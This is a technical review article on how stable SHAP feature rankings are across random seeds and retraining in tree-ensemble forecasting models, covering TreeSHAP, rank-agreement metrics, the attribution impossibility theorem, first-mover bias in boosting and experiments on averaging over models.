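# How stable are SHAP feature rankings in tree-ensemble forecasting models? Random seeds, multiple targets and the checks used

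## How a tree ensemble yields a SHAP feature ranking, and where chance enters

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a single prediction of a statistical model among the model's inputs, or features. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Analysts often use SHAP with random forests and boosted trees, which both combine many decision trees. In forecasting, an analyst usually trains one model on past demand, prices or river flow, computes SHAP values for a few hundred or a few thousand cases, averages their absolute values for each feature, and publishes the resulting ranking as the list of what drives the forecast.

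That order comes from one trained model, and training a tree ensemble usually involves random draws. The random seed is the number that fixes those draws, and it has nothing to do with demand or river flow. If another seed would have put a different feature on top, the published ranking reflects the draws as well as the data. Finding out how often that happens requires knowing which steps of the routine are random.

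### Trees, forests and boosting

A regression tree predicts a number by passing each case through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether yesterday's load exceeded 900 megawatts. Training starts with all rows in one group. The algorithm compares features and thresholds, chooses the split that most reduces the squared error around the two new group means, and repeats the search inside each group. The final groups are called leaves, and each predicts the mean target of its training rows. With the default settings of scikit-learn's *RandomForestRegressor*, a common Python implementation, splitting continues until all rows in a leaf have the same target or the leaf is too small to divide, so a single tree fits its training rows almost exactly.

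A random forest grows many such trees independently and averages their predictions. Each tree gets its own bootstrap sample of n rows, drawn with replacement from the n training rows. Some rows appear several times in a sample, and roughly 37% do not appear at all. Deep trees differ considerably from one sample to the next, and averaging cancels part of their error. scikit-learn's *Ensembles* guide gives this as the reason for injecting randomness.

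Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence. The model starts from a constant, which for squared error is the mean of the target. A small tree then fits the residuals, meaning whatever the constant left unexplained, and the model adds a fraction ν of that tree's output:

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ν h_m(x)

The next tree fits the remaining error, and so on for hundreds of rounds. The fraction ν is the learning rate, often 0.1 or less. Each boosted tree depends on all the trees before it, while the trees in a forest don't depend on each other, so chance spreads differently through the two kinds of model.

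### From one prediction to a ranking

Take a model with M features and let f(S) be its expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. The SHAP value of feature j for one case is

φ_j = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{j}} ( |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) )

where N is the set of all features and |S| counts the features in S. In words: reveal the features one at a time, record how far the expected prediction moves when feature j arrives, and average that movement over every possible order of arrival. The fraction of factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

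Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, give the example of a tree that predicts the risk of a disease from two features, fever and cough. The tree outputs 80 when a patient has both and 0 otherwise. Each of the four combinations covers a quarter of the cases, so the expected output, called the baseline, is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, revealing fever first raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, because half of the patients with fever also cough. Revealing cough then raises it from 40 to 80. In this order, fever is credited with 20 points and cough with 40, and in the opposite order the credits are swapped. Each symptom's SHAP value is its average over the two orders, which is 30, and together they account for the 60 points between the baseline and the prediction. The SHAP values of a case always add up to its prediction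 minus the baseline, a property called local accuracy.

A second tree in the same paper adds 10 points whenever the patient coughs. Its baseline is 25, and the formula gives these values for the four kinds of patient:

| Fever | Cough | Prediction | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 90 | +30 | +35 |
| no | yes | 10 | −30 | +15 |
| yes | no | 0 | +10 | −35 |
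| no | no | 0 | −10 | −15 |

To get from such a table to a statement about the whole model, analysts drop the signs and average each column. For feature j over n cases, mean absolute SHAP is

I_j = (1/n) Σ_i |φ_ij|

where φ_ij is the SHAP value of feature j in case i. Fever scores 20 and cough 25, so the global feature ranking, the list of features in order of I_j, has cough first. Older importance measures get this model wrong. Gain, which totals the error reduction from a feature's splits, and split count both put fever ahead, even though cough has the larger effect on the output. In the first tree the two features tie at 20 each, and there the slightest disturbance in training would decide which one heads the list.

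SLDS LMU's lecture slides *Global SHAP* apply the same average to a model of daily bike rentals, where temperature and year rank far ahead of the other eight features. The slides also note that mean absolute SHAP uses only the model's predictions, while permutation importance measures how much the model's error rises when a feature's values are shuffled. A feature can therefore have a high SHAP rank in a model that forecasts badly.

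Computing the formula directly is impractical for most real models because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. Lundberg, Erion and Lee's TreeSHAP algorithm avoids this by using the structure of trees. To find f(S) for one tree, the calculation starts at the root and follows the branch that fits the case wherever a split uses a feature in S. At other splits, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training rows. f(S) is the weighted average of the leaves reached. TreeSHAP in effect does this for all subsets at once by tracking what proportion of the subsets of each size flows down each branch. It tracks size because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on |S|. For M features and T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, this reduces the computation from the order of T·L·2^M to the order of T·L·D². In tests by Lundberg and colleagues, explaining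 a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 over 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

Many forecasting models predict several output targets at once, such as load in five regions or load one hour, one day and one week ahead. For a scikit-learn forest trained on several targets, the explainer in the SHAP Python library returns a separate SHAP value for every combination of case, feature and target, with a separate baseline for each target. Local accuracy then holds for each target separately. A model with 24 hourly horizons thus has 24 global feature rankings, and combining them into one list requires another rule, which the Shapley formula does not supply.

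### Where the seed acts

TreeSHAP has no random step, so it returns the same values whenever it is given the same trained model, background data and cases. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) describe this as zero estimation variability and contrast it with general-purpose explainers, whose users have to check convergence and accept some noise. A new seed can therefore change a TreeSHAP ranking only through its effect on training.

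Background data are the reference cases over which the explainer averages when it treats a feature as unknown. Since version 0.47, SHAP's TreeExplainer, the class that implements TreeSHAP, by default uses a background table if the analyst supplies one and otherwise uses the training-row counts stored in the trees. In a bootstrapped forest those counts differ from seed to seed, so the reference changes with the model. Passing the same table for every seed avoids this and makes the comparison cleaner. If the table is large, SHAP's masker for tabular data keeps at most 100 rows by default. The sampling function behind it uses a fixed seed of 0, so the result is repeatable but rests on one arbitrary subset. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0, from May 2026, added a log message for when the masker subsamples the table.

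The random seed can affect a regression forest in three ways. It determines the bootstrap rows for each tree and, if the analyst has limited the number of features considered at each split, which features those are. It also determines which split is chosen when two offer exactly the same improvement, because scikit-learn shuffles the features at every split.

By default, a regression forest in the current scikit-learn has 100 trees, uses bootstrap sampling, and sets max_features to 1.0, so every feature is considered at every split. Chance then enters only through the bootstrap rows and ties. Much of the literature assumes a different setting. *Hyperparameters and Tuning Strategies for Random Forest* (Probst, Wright and Boulesteix, 2019) lists a third of the features as the typical default for regression, and explains that this affects more than noise. Strong features tend to be chosen and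 mask weaker ones when all are considered, but a random third sometimes leaves out the stronger features, so a moderate one is chosen instead. Rankings from the two settings may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the seed.

The seed parameter, random_state, has no fixed value by default, so two runs of the same script can produce different forests. Analysts commonly set it to a number such as 42. This makes the ranking repeatable, which is useful for auditing, but does not show whether another seed would give the same order.

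Adding trees makes a SHAP ranking more stable across seeds, at least in a forest. SHAP values add across trees, so a forest's SHAP value for a given case is the average of its trees' values. With the training data and background table fixed, the trees are independent draws, and the seed-to-seed standard deviation of their average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trees. Going from 100 trees to 1,000 cuts it by a factor of about 3.2. The number of trees needed to settle the ranking depends on the gaps between features in mean absolute SHAP. A few trees are enough when the gap is wide, but a very narrow gap may need thousands. Probst and colleagues report that stable importance scores generally take more trees than good predictions do, and cite simulations that needed several thousand. Their evidence concerns permutation importance, but the averaging described above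 gives reason to expect the same of SHAP, so a forest whose forecast error stopped improving at 100 trees may still have an unsettled ranking.

Boosting does not average out random choices this way, because an early one changes the residuals that all later trees fit. More of its randomness is also optional. Boosting software can draw a fraction of the rows for each tree (half is a typical value in the scikit-learn guide) or a subset of the features. Scikit-learn's faster, histogram-based version also switches on early stopping above 10,000 rows, and the seed then determines which rows go into the validation set. With all these options off and no tied splits, a boosted model is the same under any seed, so a ranking that does not change across seeds may only mean that the analyst left the options off.

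Strictly, seed variation is the difference between models trained on the same data with different seeds. Data variation comes from training on different rows, folds or periods, and forecasters encounter it whenever they refit a model on a new month of data. Sampling noise arises after training, in explainers that approximate the Shapley formula from a random sample of feature subsets or orders. Kernel SHAP, a general-purpose approximation, works this way. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) documents repeated runs on the same model that produce different leading features.

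Published work does not always distinguish the three. In *The best way to select features?*, Man and Chan (2020) set out to study what they call the "random seed" problem in random forests. They note that TreeSHAP would score zero on their instability index for any fixed forest, and that cross-validation would change the forest and hence the ranking. They then use a permutation-based explainer, which samples feature orders, to imitate the effect of seeds. Their SHAP figures therefore measure sampling noise and give little information about how retraining a forest would change a TreeSHAP ranking.

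*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that the number of feature pairs with an unstable order can depend on the experimental design. When each of 50 seeds had its own split into training and test rows, 162 pairs (37%) were unstable. When all 50 models shared the same training rows and test set, and each model used 80% row subsampling, 102 pairs (23%) were unstable. The paper attributes the difference to the changing test sets, but a new split also changes the training rows, so the extra 60 pairs probably reflect both changes. The 23% is the cleaner estimate of the effect of the seed alone.

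### Measuring whether two rankings agree

Spearman correlation compares two rankings through the differences in each feature's position. With p features, no ties, and d_j for the difference in rank of feature j,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_j d_j² / ( p (p² − 1) )

A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Kendall's tau is the number of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Top-k overlap, also known as the Jaccard index, compares only the k highest-ranked features. It is the number of features in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one.

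Suppose one seed ranks five features as temperature, humidity, wind, weekday, holiday, and another seed swaps temperature and humidity. Two features have each moved one place, so the squared differences sum to 2 and Spearman is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. One of the ten pairs has flipped, so Kendall is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Top-2 and top-3 overlap are both 1. Most readers would consider these scores good, but only top-1 overlap, which is 0, shows that the most important feature has changed. Spearman and Kendall would be the same if weekday and holiday had swapped instead, a change few readers would care about.

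Longer lists make the problem worse. With 47 features, a swap of the top two leaves Spearman at 0.9999. Spearman can also fall when features that barely matter change places and the top of the ranking stays the same. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) reports such a case in a classification task with 47 features and 190 pairs of seeds. Spearman averaged 0.917 for a linear model and only 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles, whose many near-zero features change places freely. The tree ensembles had the highest top-5 overlap, with 0.80 for boosting and 0.76 for the random forest. Two top-5 lists with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67, on this measure, so an average of 0.80 means that quite a few pairs of seeds differed in at least one of the five.

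All of these measures score whole lists. For a claim about two particular features, such as "temperature matters more than humidity", it is more direct to train many models and count how many rank each feature higher. The flip rate is the share of models that put the pair in the less common order, so it cannot exceed 50%. Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two independently trained models order the pair differently. If a share q of models puts humidity first, pairwise disagreement is 2q(1 − q). A flip rate of 10% therefore means 18% disagreement, and a flip rate of 30% means 42%. The expected Kendall's tau between two independently trained models is 1 minus twice the average pairwise disagreement over all pairs of features.

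"Flip rate" has no standard definition, so a reported value needs checking before it is compared with another. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports a maximum flip rate of 0.51 across its 50 models. This cannot be the share of models that rank two features in the less common order, because that share cannot exceed 0.5. It matches the share of model pairs that disagree about the order. If 25 models rank the two features one way and 25 the other, 625 of the 1,225 possible model pairs disagree, or 0.51. For those two features, the order given by a single trained model is no better than chance.

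## What the mathematics says about seeds and correlated features

Whether two features keep their order under a new seed depends on the gap between their scores and how much training noise changes that gap. In a random forest, the size of the noise follows from how the forest averages its trees. Boosting has no equally simple rule, and the main results for it depend on assumptions about how it divides credit between features that carry the same information.

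### Seed noise in a forest

A forest's SHAP value is the average of the SHAP values from its T trees, which are independent draws once the training data and background table are fixed. Its variance across seeds is therefore the variance of a single tree's SHAP value divided by T, and its standard deviation falls as 1/√T.

Suppose that features A and B are near-copies, that every tree gives 0.4 units of credit to one of them and none to the other, and that 52.5% of trees credit A. The mean gap is 0.4 × (0.525 − 0.475) = 0.02 in favour of A, and the gap varies from tree to tree with a standard deviation of almost exactly 0.4. Averaging over a forest of 100 trees reduces the standard deviation to 0.04, twice the mean gap. If the average gap is roughly normally distributed, the forest ranks B above A with probability Φ(−0.5), about 31%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

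| Trees | Standard deviation of the gap | Gap ÷ standard deviation | Forests with B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 400 | 0.020 | 1.00 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 1.58 | 6% |
| 2,500 | 0.008 | 2.50 | 0.6% |

Ranking B first is wrong only in the sense that an infinitely large forest trained on the same data would rank A first. If the gap between A and B were 0.01, the number of trees in each row would be four times as large.

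The 1/T rule is only approximate for mean absolute SHAP, because the absolute value is taken after averaging over the trees. When the forest's SHAP value for a case is far from zero relative to its noise, the sign is stable and the score is still a plain average over trees, so the rule is unaffected. Near zero, noise raises the score on average. Suppose a feature's SHAP value for a case would be 0 in an infinite forest, and the values from single trees have standard deviation τ around 0. The expected absolute value in a forest of T trees is then τ√(2/(πT)), which is 0.08τ with 100 trees and 0.016τ with 2,500. Small forests therefore overstate the importance of weak features, especially those on which the trees disagree most.

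*Measuring the Algorithmic Convergence of Randomized Ensembles* (Lopes, Wu and Lee, 2019) points out that uneven convergence of this sort can distort a ranking when importance scores are plain averages over trees. It estimates the remaining error from a single forest by resampling the trees with replacement, averaging the importance scores of the resampled trees, and recording the largest change in any feature's score. Because the error shrinks as 1/√T, it can also be extrapolated from a small forest to a larger one, which worked in the paper's experiments for forests at least four times the size. The same resampling should work for SHAP if the analyst stores each tree's SHAP values and takes absolute values only after averaging.

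### What more trees leave in place

An infinite forest has no seed variation because, as *On the asymptotics of random forests* (2014) explains, only finite forests depend on the particular random draws behind their trees. An infinite forest still depends on the training rows, so a new sample of rows gives a different forest.

Several analyses of forest error separate the two parts. *Random Jump Forests* (2026), which concerns forests that estimate transition rates, has one term proportional to 1/n for the n training rows and another proportional to one over the number of trees. Adding trees shrinks only the latter. *Asymptotic Theory and Phase Transitions for Variable Importance in Quantile Regression Forests* (2025) divides the error into tree randomness, which vanishes as the forest grows, fluctuation from the training data, and bias. Neither result is about SHAP, but the same split holds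 for any quantity that a forest averages over its trees:

variance of the gap = V_data + V_tree / T

V_tree is the variance between trees grown on the same data, and V_data is the variance between infinite forests grown on different samples. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) describes forest variance as the correlation between trees multiplied by the variance of a single tree. That product equals V_data, since the trees in a forest are correlated only because they learn from the same rows.

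Suppose, in the example above, that the gap also varies between data samples, with a standard deviation of 0.03. With 100 trees the total standard deviation is 0.05, and refitting on a new sample with a new seed ranks B first 34% of the time. This falls to 26% with 2,500 trees and 25% with infinitely many. The 2,500-tree forest gives the same order under nearly every seed, yet a refit on next month's data could easily reverse it.

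### From a gap and its noise to a flip rate

The calculation for the forest carries over to any kind of model. Train many models, and let D be the difference between two features' mean absolute SHAP in one of them. Write Δ for the size of the average difference and σ for its standard deviation across models. If D follows a normal distribution, then

flip rate = Φ(−Δ/σ)

A Δ/σ ratio of 0 gives 50%, a ratio of 1 gives 16%, and a ratio of 2 gives 2.3%. Here σ reflects seed variation if only the seed changed between the models, and both seed and data variation if the rows changed as well.

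*The Attribution Impossibility* states this formula and compares it with observed flip rates for 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets:

| Δ/σ | Pairs | Observed flip rate | Φ(−Δ/σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 674 | 18.0% | 40.1% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 261 | 22.9% | 22.7% |
| 1 to 1.28 | 99 | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1.96 to 3 | 115 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 or more | 113 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

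The predicted flip rates match the observed ones closely when the ratio is above 0.5 but poorly below it, where half of the pairs lie. The paper treats the overestimate for near-ties as a safe error, because it flags too many pairs and misses few. But a normally distributed difference with a ratio below 0.5 would flip at least 31% of the time, so the observed average of 18% means that many of these differences are far from normal. A likely cause is features that the models hardly use. If both features score exactly zero in some models, those models count as ties, which lower the observed flip rate.

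Part of the agreement elsewhere arises because the ratio and the flip rate are calculated from the same models. The paper reports the size of this effect for a closely related statistic, Δ/σ multiplied by the square root of the number of models. Its correlation with the flip rate was −0.56 in purely random scores, compared with −0.89 for boosted models of breast cancer data. The paper also gives an error bound for differences that are not normal, but with the constant it uses, the bound is never below 0.47. Since a flip rate cannot exceed 0.5, the bound guarantees almost nothing, and the formula depends on the differences being close to normal. For the breast cancer models, a standard test found no clear departure from normality in 412 of 435 pairs. The formula has stronger theoretical support for forests than for boosted models, because averages of many independent trees tend towards a normal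 distribution.

### Why correlation alone is not enough

The pairs that flip tend to be both correlated and similar in importance because similar importance makes Δ small and correlation raises σ, and both reduce Δ/σ. Consider a linear regression with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ. Moving an amount δ of weight from one coefficient to the other changes the prediction by δ times the difference between the features. The variance of that change is 2δ²(1 − ρ), which is only 0.02δ² at ρ = 0.99, so models that give most of the weight to one feature predict almost as well as models that favour the other. For n rows with noise variance s², the variance of the estimated difference between the coefficients is at least 2s²/(n(1 − ρ)). This lower bound is ten times as large at a correlation of 0.9 as at zero, and a hundred times as large at 0.99.

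Trees respond similarly when features A and B are near-copies. A split on A leaves little for B to explain in that part of the tree, so one of them gets much more of the credit within a single tree. If the features carry separate information, most trees split on both, and the difference between the two features' scores varies less.

Two correlated features can keep the same order despite this noise if their effects differ enough. If temperature matters three times as much as a correlated humidity reading, credit may shift between them in every retrained model without reversing their order. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports simulations of boosted models at a correlation of 0.9. The order of two features flipped in about half of the models when their effects were equal, but never when their coefficients were 1.5 and 0.5.

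Two features can swap ranks because their importance is similar, even if they are uncorrelated. When Δ is exactly zero, the flip rate is 50% whether the features are unrelated, partly correlated or copies of each other. Exact equality is rare in real data, though, and correlation matters in practice because it lets noise reverse gaps that would otherwise be large enough to keep the ranking stable.

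### The impossibility theorem

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, from May 2026, Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads prove that no ranking of correlated features can have three desirable properties at once. They define the properties as follows:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j the higher importance score.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
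- **Complete:** the ranking orders every pair of features and leaves no ties.

The theorem's one premise, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, some model in the class scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. The name comes from the Rashomon effect, the existence of many models that predict about equally well but rely on different features.

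The proof takes four steps:

1. Let model f score j above k, and let model f′ score k above j.
2. A complete ranking must put one of the two first. Say it is j.
3. A stable ranking then puts j first for f′ as well.
4. A ranking that is faithful to f′ puts k first, which is a contradiction.

An analyst therefore has to give up one property. Giving up stability means reporting the ranking of one particular model. This is reasonable for documenting the model a utility actually runs, but the ranking may not describe what drives demand. Giving up completeness means reporting ties, for example temperature and dew point tied at the top of the list. The paper recommends this option, with scores averaged over many models.

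Giving up faithfulness means imposing one order on all models. For two interchangeable features, any fixed order contradicts half of the models. According to the paper, the best fixed order ranks features by their expected scores, but interchangeable features have equal expected scores, so this option also ends in a tie. In practice, scores averaged over a finite number of models will rarely be identical, so someone has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie.

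The theorem alone adds little to the observation that models disagree. Stability in this sense requires every model to give the same order, so a single exception among a million models satisfies the premise. The theorem does not show how often the order changes. An appendix comparing the result with Arrow's theorem on voting describes the core the two results share, that no constant ranking can match models that disagree, as "a one-line observation, not a theorem." Lean, a computer proof checker, has verified the proof, which confirms the logic but not that the premise holds for a given dataset and training routine.

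According to the paper, the premise should hold when swapping features j and k leaves the data-generating process unchanged and the training algorithm treats all columns alike. Every possible dataset is then as likely as the same dataset with the two columns swapped, and training on the swapped version swaps the two features' scores. Barring exact ties, each order therefore has a probability of one half.

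That probability is over datasets and seeds together. In any one dataset, one of the columns usually has a slight edge, so changing only the seed need not reverse the order half the time. A very large forest would give the same order under almost every seed, although a fresh sample might reverse it. The paper calls such rankings a coin flip, which can overstate how often they reverse when only the seed changes. It also lists zero correlation as an exception to the theorem, but the symmetry argument also applies to uncorrelated features with identical effects.

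### How unevenly boosting divides credit

The paper also estimates how unequal the scores within a correlated group become. The estimate relies on a mechanism that *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes in more detail. When two features are nearly interchangeable, a tiny numerical difference decides which one the first tree uses. Later trees fit the residuals that this tree leaves. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads hypothesise that these residuals continue to favour the feature used first, so it accumulates credit over hundreds of trees.

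*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this into a formula by assuming that the first feature receives T/(2 − ρ²) splits and every other member of the group receives (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the ratio between the leader's score and another member's is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

This ratio grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. Shallow trees need a correction because a single split captures only part of a feature's signal. A stump (a tree with one split) replaces a normally distributed feature with two values at ±√(2/π) standard deviations, which retain 2/π, or about 64%, of its variance. The corrected ratio is 1/(1 − αρ²), with α close to 2/π for stumps. With α = 2/π, the ratio is at most about 2.75, even for perfect copies.

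The authors counted splits in boosted models with 100 trees, trained on 2,000 simulated rows with ten features in two correlated groups:

| Ratio of split counts | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
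| Depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The corrected formula fits stumps well. At depth 3, however, the ratio hardly changes with correlation, and at depth 10 it is above 2 even when the features are weakly correlated. The paper describes its quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions, which seems generous for the uncorrected formula, since at ρ = 0.95 it gives nearly eight times the ratio observed at depth 3. These runs also used a learning rate of 1.0, while the derivation assumes a small one and forecasters typically use 0.1 or less.

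The residual argument is also open to question. Consider a linear version of boosting in which each round adds a fraction ν of the best fit on a single feature. Suppose A and B have correlation ρ and start with the same covariance c with the target. If the first round uses A, the residual has covariance c(1 − ν) with A and c(1 − νρ) with B. The covariance with B is larger, so the next round uses B, and the two features share the credit. Trees are not linear, so this example does not rule out a first-mover effect, but it shows that fitting residuals is not enough to produce one.

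Caraker and colleagues provide some direct evidence of concentration. They simulated a group of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single boosted model, the leading feature's share of the group's importance rose steadily. The share stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models. This is consistent with their hypothesis, but longer boosting also fits chance differences between the columns in a sample more closely, which could produce the same pattern.

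The ratio also depends on the assumption that attribution is proportional to split counts. The fever-and-cough tree is a simple counterexample, because fever has more splits but cough has the higher mean absolute SHAP. *The Attribution Impossibility* tests the assumption by dividing each feature's mean absolute SHAP by its number of splits in 50 boosted models of the breast cancer data. Exact proportionality would give the same quotient for every feature in a model. The quotients had a standard deviation equal to 35% of their mean for stumps, 60% at depth 3 and 66% at depths 6 and 10. With that much scatter, a ratio of split counts is only a rough guide to a ratio of SHAP scores, especially in the deeper trees common in practice. The impossibility theorem does not need this assumption.

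For random forests, the paper gives a ratio of 1 + O(1/√T), meaning that the excess over 1 shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of trees. No residuals pass from one tree to the next, so each of m interchangeable features has the same expected share of the splits, and random deviations from that share become relatively smaller as the forest grows. The paper describes this argument as informal and reports no experimental test of it, and the corresponding Lean file contains only documentation. The paper gives an infinite ratio for the lasso, a linear method that, according to the paper, keeps only one feature from each correlated group. It gives no general formula for neural networks.

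### The number of features tried at each split

The forest bound assumes that every feature in a correlated group has the same expected number of splits. How realistic this is for a given dataset depends largely on how many features are candidates at each split. If all of them are, as in scikit-learn by default, and A has a slight advantage over B that bootstrap sampling rarely reverses, nearly every tree will split on A when the two compete. The ratio then settles well above 1, and adding trees does not lower it.

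Trying fewer features gives B a chance whenever A is missing from the draw. Take 30 features, and suppose that A always beats B in a direct contest and that the forest splits on one of the two whenever either is available. The shares of these splits follow from counting the possible draws:

| Features tried | Only A available | Only B available | Both available | Splits that go to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
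| 30 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 26% | 26% | 49% | 74% |
| 10 | 41% | 41% | 18% | 59% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Real forests don't follow this pattern exactly, because other features also compete and B may still be useful further down a branch that has already split on A. Still, trying a third of the features spreads credit across a correlated group, while trying all of them can concentrate it on one member. Column sampling has a similar effect in boosting. Caraker and colleagues expect it to weaken the first-mover advantage but not remove it.

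Sharing credit more equally between correlated features A and B narrows the gap between them, so their order is more likely to change with the seed. Concentrating credit on A widens the gap and keeps the order stable across seeds, but that order may come from a small chance difference in one sample and reverse when the data change.

The setting can also change which feature ranks first. Suppose that A and B together are worth 0.6 units and an unrelated feature C is worth 0.4. If A receives all of the shared credit, it ranks first. If the credit is split 59 to 41, A has about 0.35 and B about 0.25, so C ranks first. Retraining with new seeds would not reveal this, because every seed would use the same setting.

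## Controlled experiments on what makes rankings move

Retraining a forecasting model usually changes the seed, the rows and the tuned settings together, and sometimes also the cases used for SHAP. Controlled experiments change some of these and hold the rest fixed. Most of the published experiments use boosted trees, on simulated data or a breast cancer classification task. They are better evidence of what can change a ranking than of how much a particular forecasting model's ranking would change.

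### Early splits in boosting

Caraker and colleagues think a feature gains an advantage in boosting by being used first, which they call first-mover bias. Their simplest example is linear boosting with two features, A and B, that have variance 1 and correlation ρ. The target is A plus noise. The first round uses A and removes a fraction η of its effect. In the second round, the possible gain from a feature is its squared covariance with the residual, which is (1 − η)² for A and ρ²(1 − η)² for B. A's gain is larger by a factor of 1/ρ², or 1.23 at a correlation of 0.9, so boosting chooses A again.

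Only A affects the target in this example, and its gain was already larger by the same factor in the first round, so the example does not show an arbitrary choice reinforcing itself. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that when both features matter equally, linear boosting alternates between them and no concentration builds up. They suggest that real boosted models behave differently because trees split at thresholds, because the feature at the root of a deep tree affects the splits below it, and because column sampling can give one feature a few extra early splits by chance. They do not test these explanations separately. The main evidence for first-mover bias is therefore the simulation in which the leading feature's share of the credit grew as they added trees to a single model.

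### One model or an average of many

Their largest set of simulations has 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten groups of five. The target is a weighted sum of the ten group averages plus noise. The five features in a group therefore matter equally, while the weights of the groups range from 2.0 down to 0. The experiments use XGBoost, a popular boosting library, and compare four main ways of producing a ranking:

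- **Single best model:** train 30 models with different settings and explain the most accurate one.
- **Large single model:** train one boosted sequence of about 15,000 trees.
- **Seed averaging:** train 30 models with the same settings but different seeds, and average their SHAP values.
- **DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP):** average the SHAP values of models that differ deliberately.

DASH has five steps:

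1. Train 200 models with randomly drawn settings, allowing each tree to use only 10% to 50% of the features.
2. Keep the models whose validation error is close to the best.
3. Choose up to 30 of these that rely on different features. The procedure starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one least like those already chosen.
4. Compute TreeSHAP values for the chosen models on the same held-out cases, and average them case by case.
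5. Flag the features whose SHAP values differ most between models.

The fourth step averages signed SHAP values, then takes absolute values. *The Attribution Impossibility* uses the name DASH for a slightly different calculation, which averages the models' mean absolute SHAP scores. If one model gives a feature +2 for some case and another gives it −2, the feature scores 0 for that case under the first calculation and 2 under the second.

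Caraker and colleagues repeated each procedure 50 times and defined stability as the average Spearman correlation between the resulting rankings. They also ran a random forest for comparison. At a within-group correlation of 0.9, the results were:

| Method | Stability | Top-5 agreement | Prediction error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best model | 0.958 | 0.55 | 0.613 |
| Large single model | 0.938 | 0.43 | 0.733 |
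| Seed averaging | 0.978 | 0.92 | 0.576 |
| DASH | 0.977 | 0.86 | 0.591 |
| Random forest | 0.978 | 0.38 | 0.957 |

Averaging clearly helped, but DASH's more elaborate model selection did not make the ranking more stable than plain seed averaging did. Choosing models at random from those that passed the accuracy filter gave a stability of 0.976. The benefit apparently comes from averaging independently trained models, regardless of how the analyst picks them.

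The stability scores look high partly because Spearman correlation is not very sensitive to changes within groups. A method that always put the ten groups in the right order but shuffled the five features in each group at random would have an expected score of 0.990. All five methods scored lower, so features must also have moved between groups. Top-5 agreement shows these moves more clearly. The five features of the strongest group should always fill the top five places, but single boosted models often rank weaker features there.

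The random forest's stability matched that of the averaging methods, but its top-5 agreement was the lowest in the table, so relying on overall rank correlation can be misleading. The paper suggests that an inaccurate forest may produce a stable but incorrect ranking. That could explain why the forest's rankings disagree with the true weights, but not why its own runs disagree with each other.

None of the figures in the table isolates the effect of the seed, because every repetition used newly simulated data. The single best model also had its settings chosen again each time. When the data stayed fixed, stability rose to 0.978 for the single best model and 0.995 for DASH.

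Another experiment combined seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds. For the single best model, the model seed accounted for 41% of the variation in importance scores and the data for 38%, with the rest due to interaction and noise. DASH reduced the variation from model seeds by 86% but the variation from data by only 31%, so the data accounted for 74% of what remained. This fits the earlier distinction between noise that averaging can remove and noise that comes from the training rows. It may also explain why DASH still had a stability of 0.976 when a stricter accuracy filter left it with only four models on average.

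The poor result for the large single model is harder to interpret. Caraker and colleagues attribute it to first-mover bias among correlated features, but the model also predicted much worse than the other boosted methods, which suggests overfitting. Its stability was 0.020 lower than the single best model's when the feature correlation was 0.9, and 0.017 lower when the features were uncorrelated. If competition between correlated features were the main cause, the gap should have been much smaller without correlation.

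Averaging improved stability more when the target included a squared term, an interaction and a sine wave. With features correlated at 0.9, stability was 0.811 for the single best model, 0.857 for seed averaging and 0.887 for DASH. With uncorrelated features, all three scored between 0.931 and 0.935. Forecasting problems often have nonlinear effects and correlated inputs, so this simulation is probably closer to practice than the linear one.

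Averaging can also increase the credit given to a feature that has no effect. In a two-feature test at a correlation of 0.9, only the first feature affected the target. The second received 6.8% of the total credit in the single best model, 7.4% with seed averaging and 8.9% with DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%. The order of the two features never changed, but an analyst who read the scores as shares of influence would overstate the second feature's influence.

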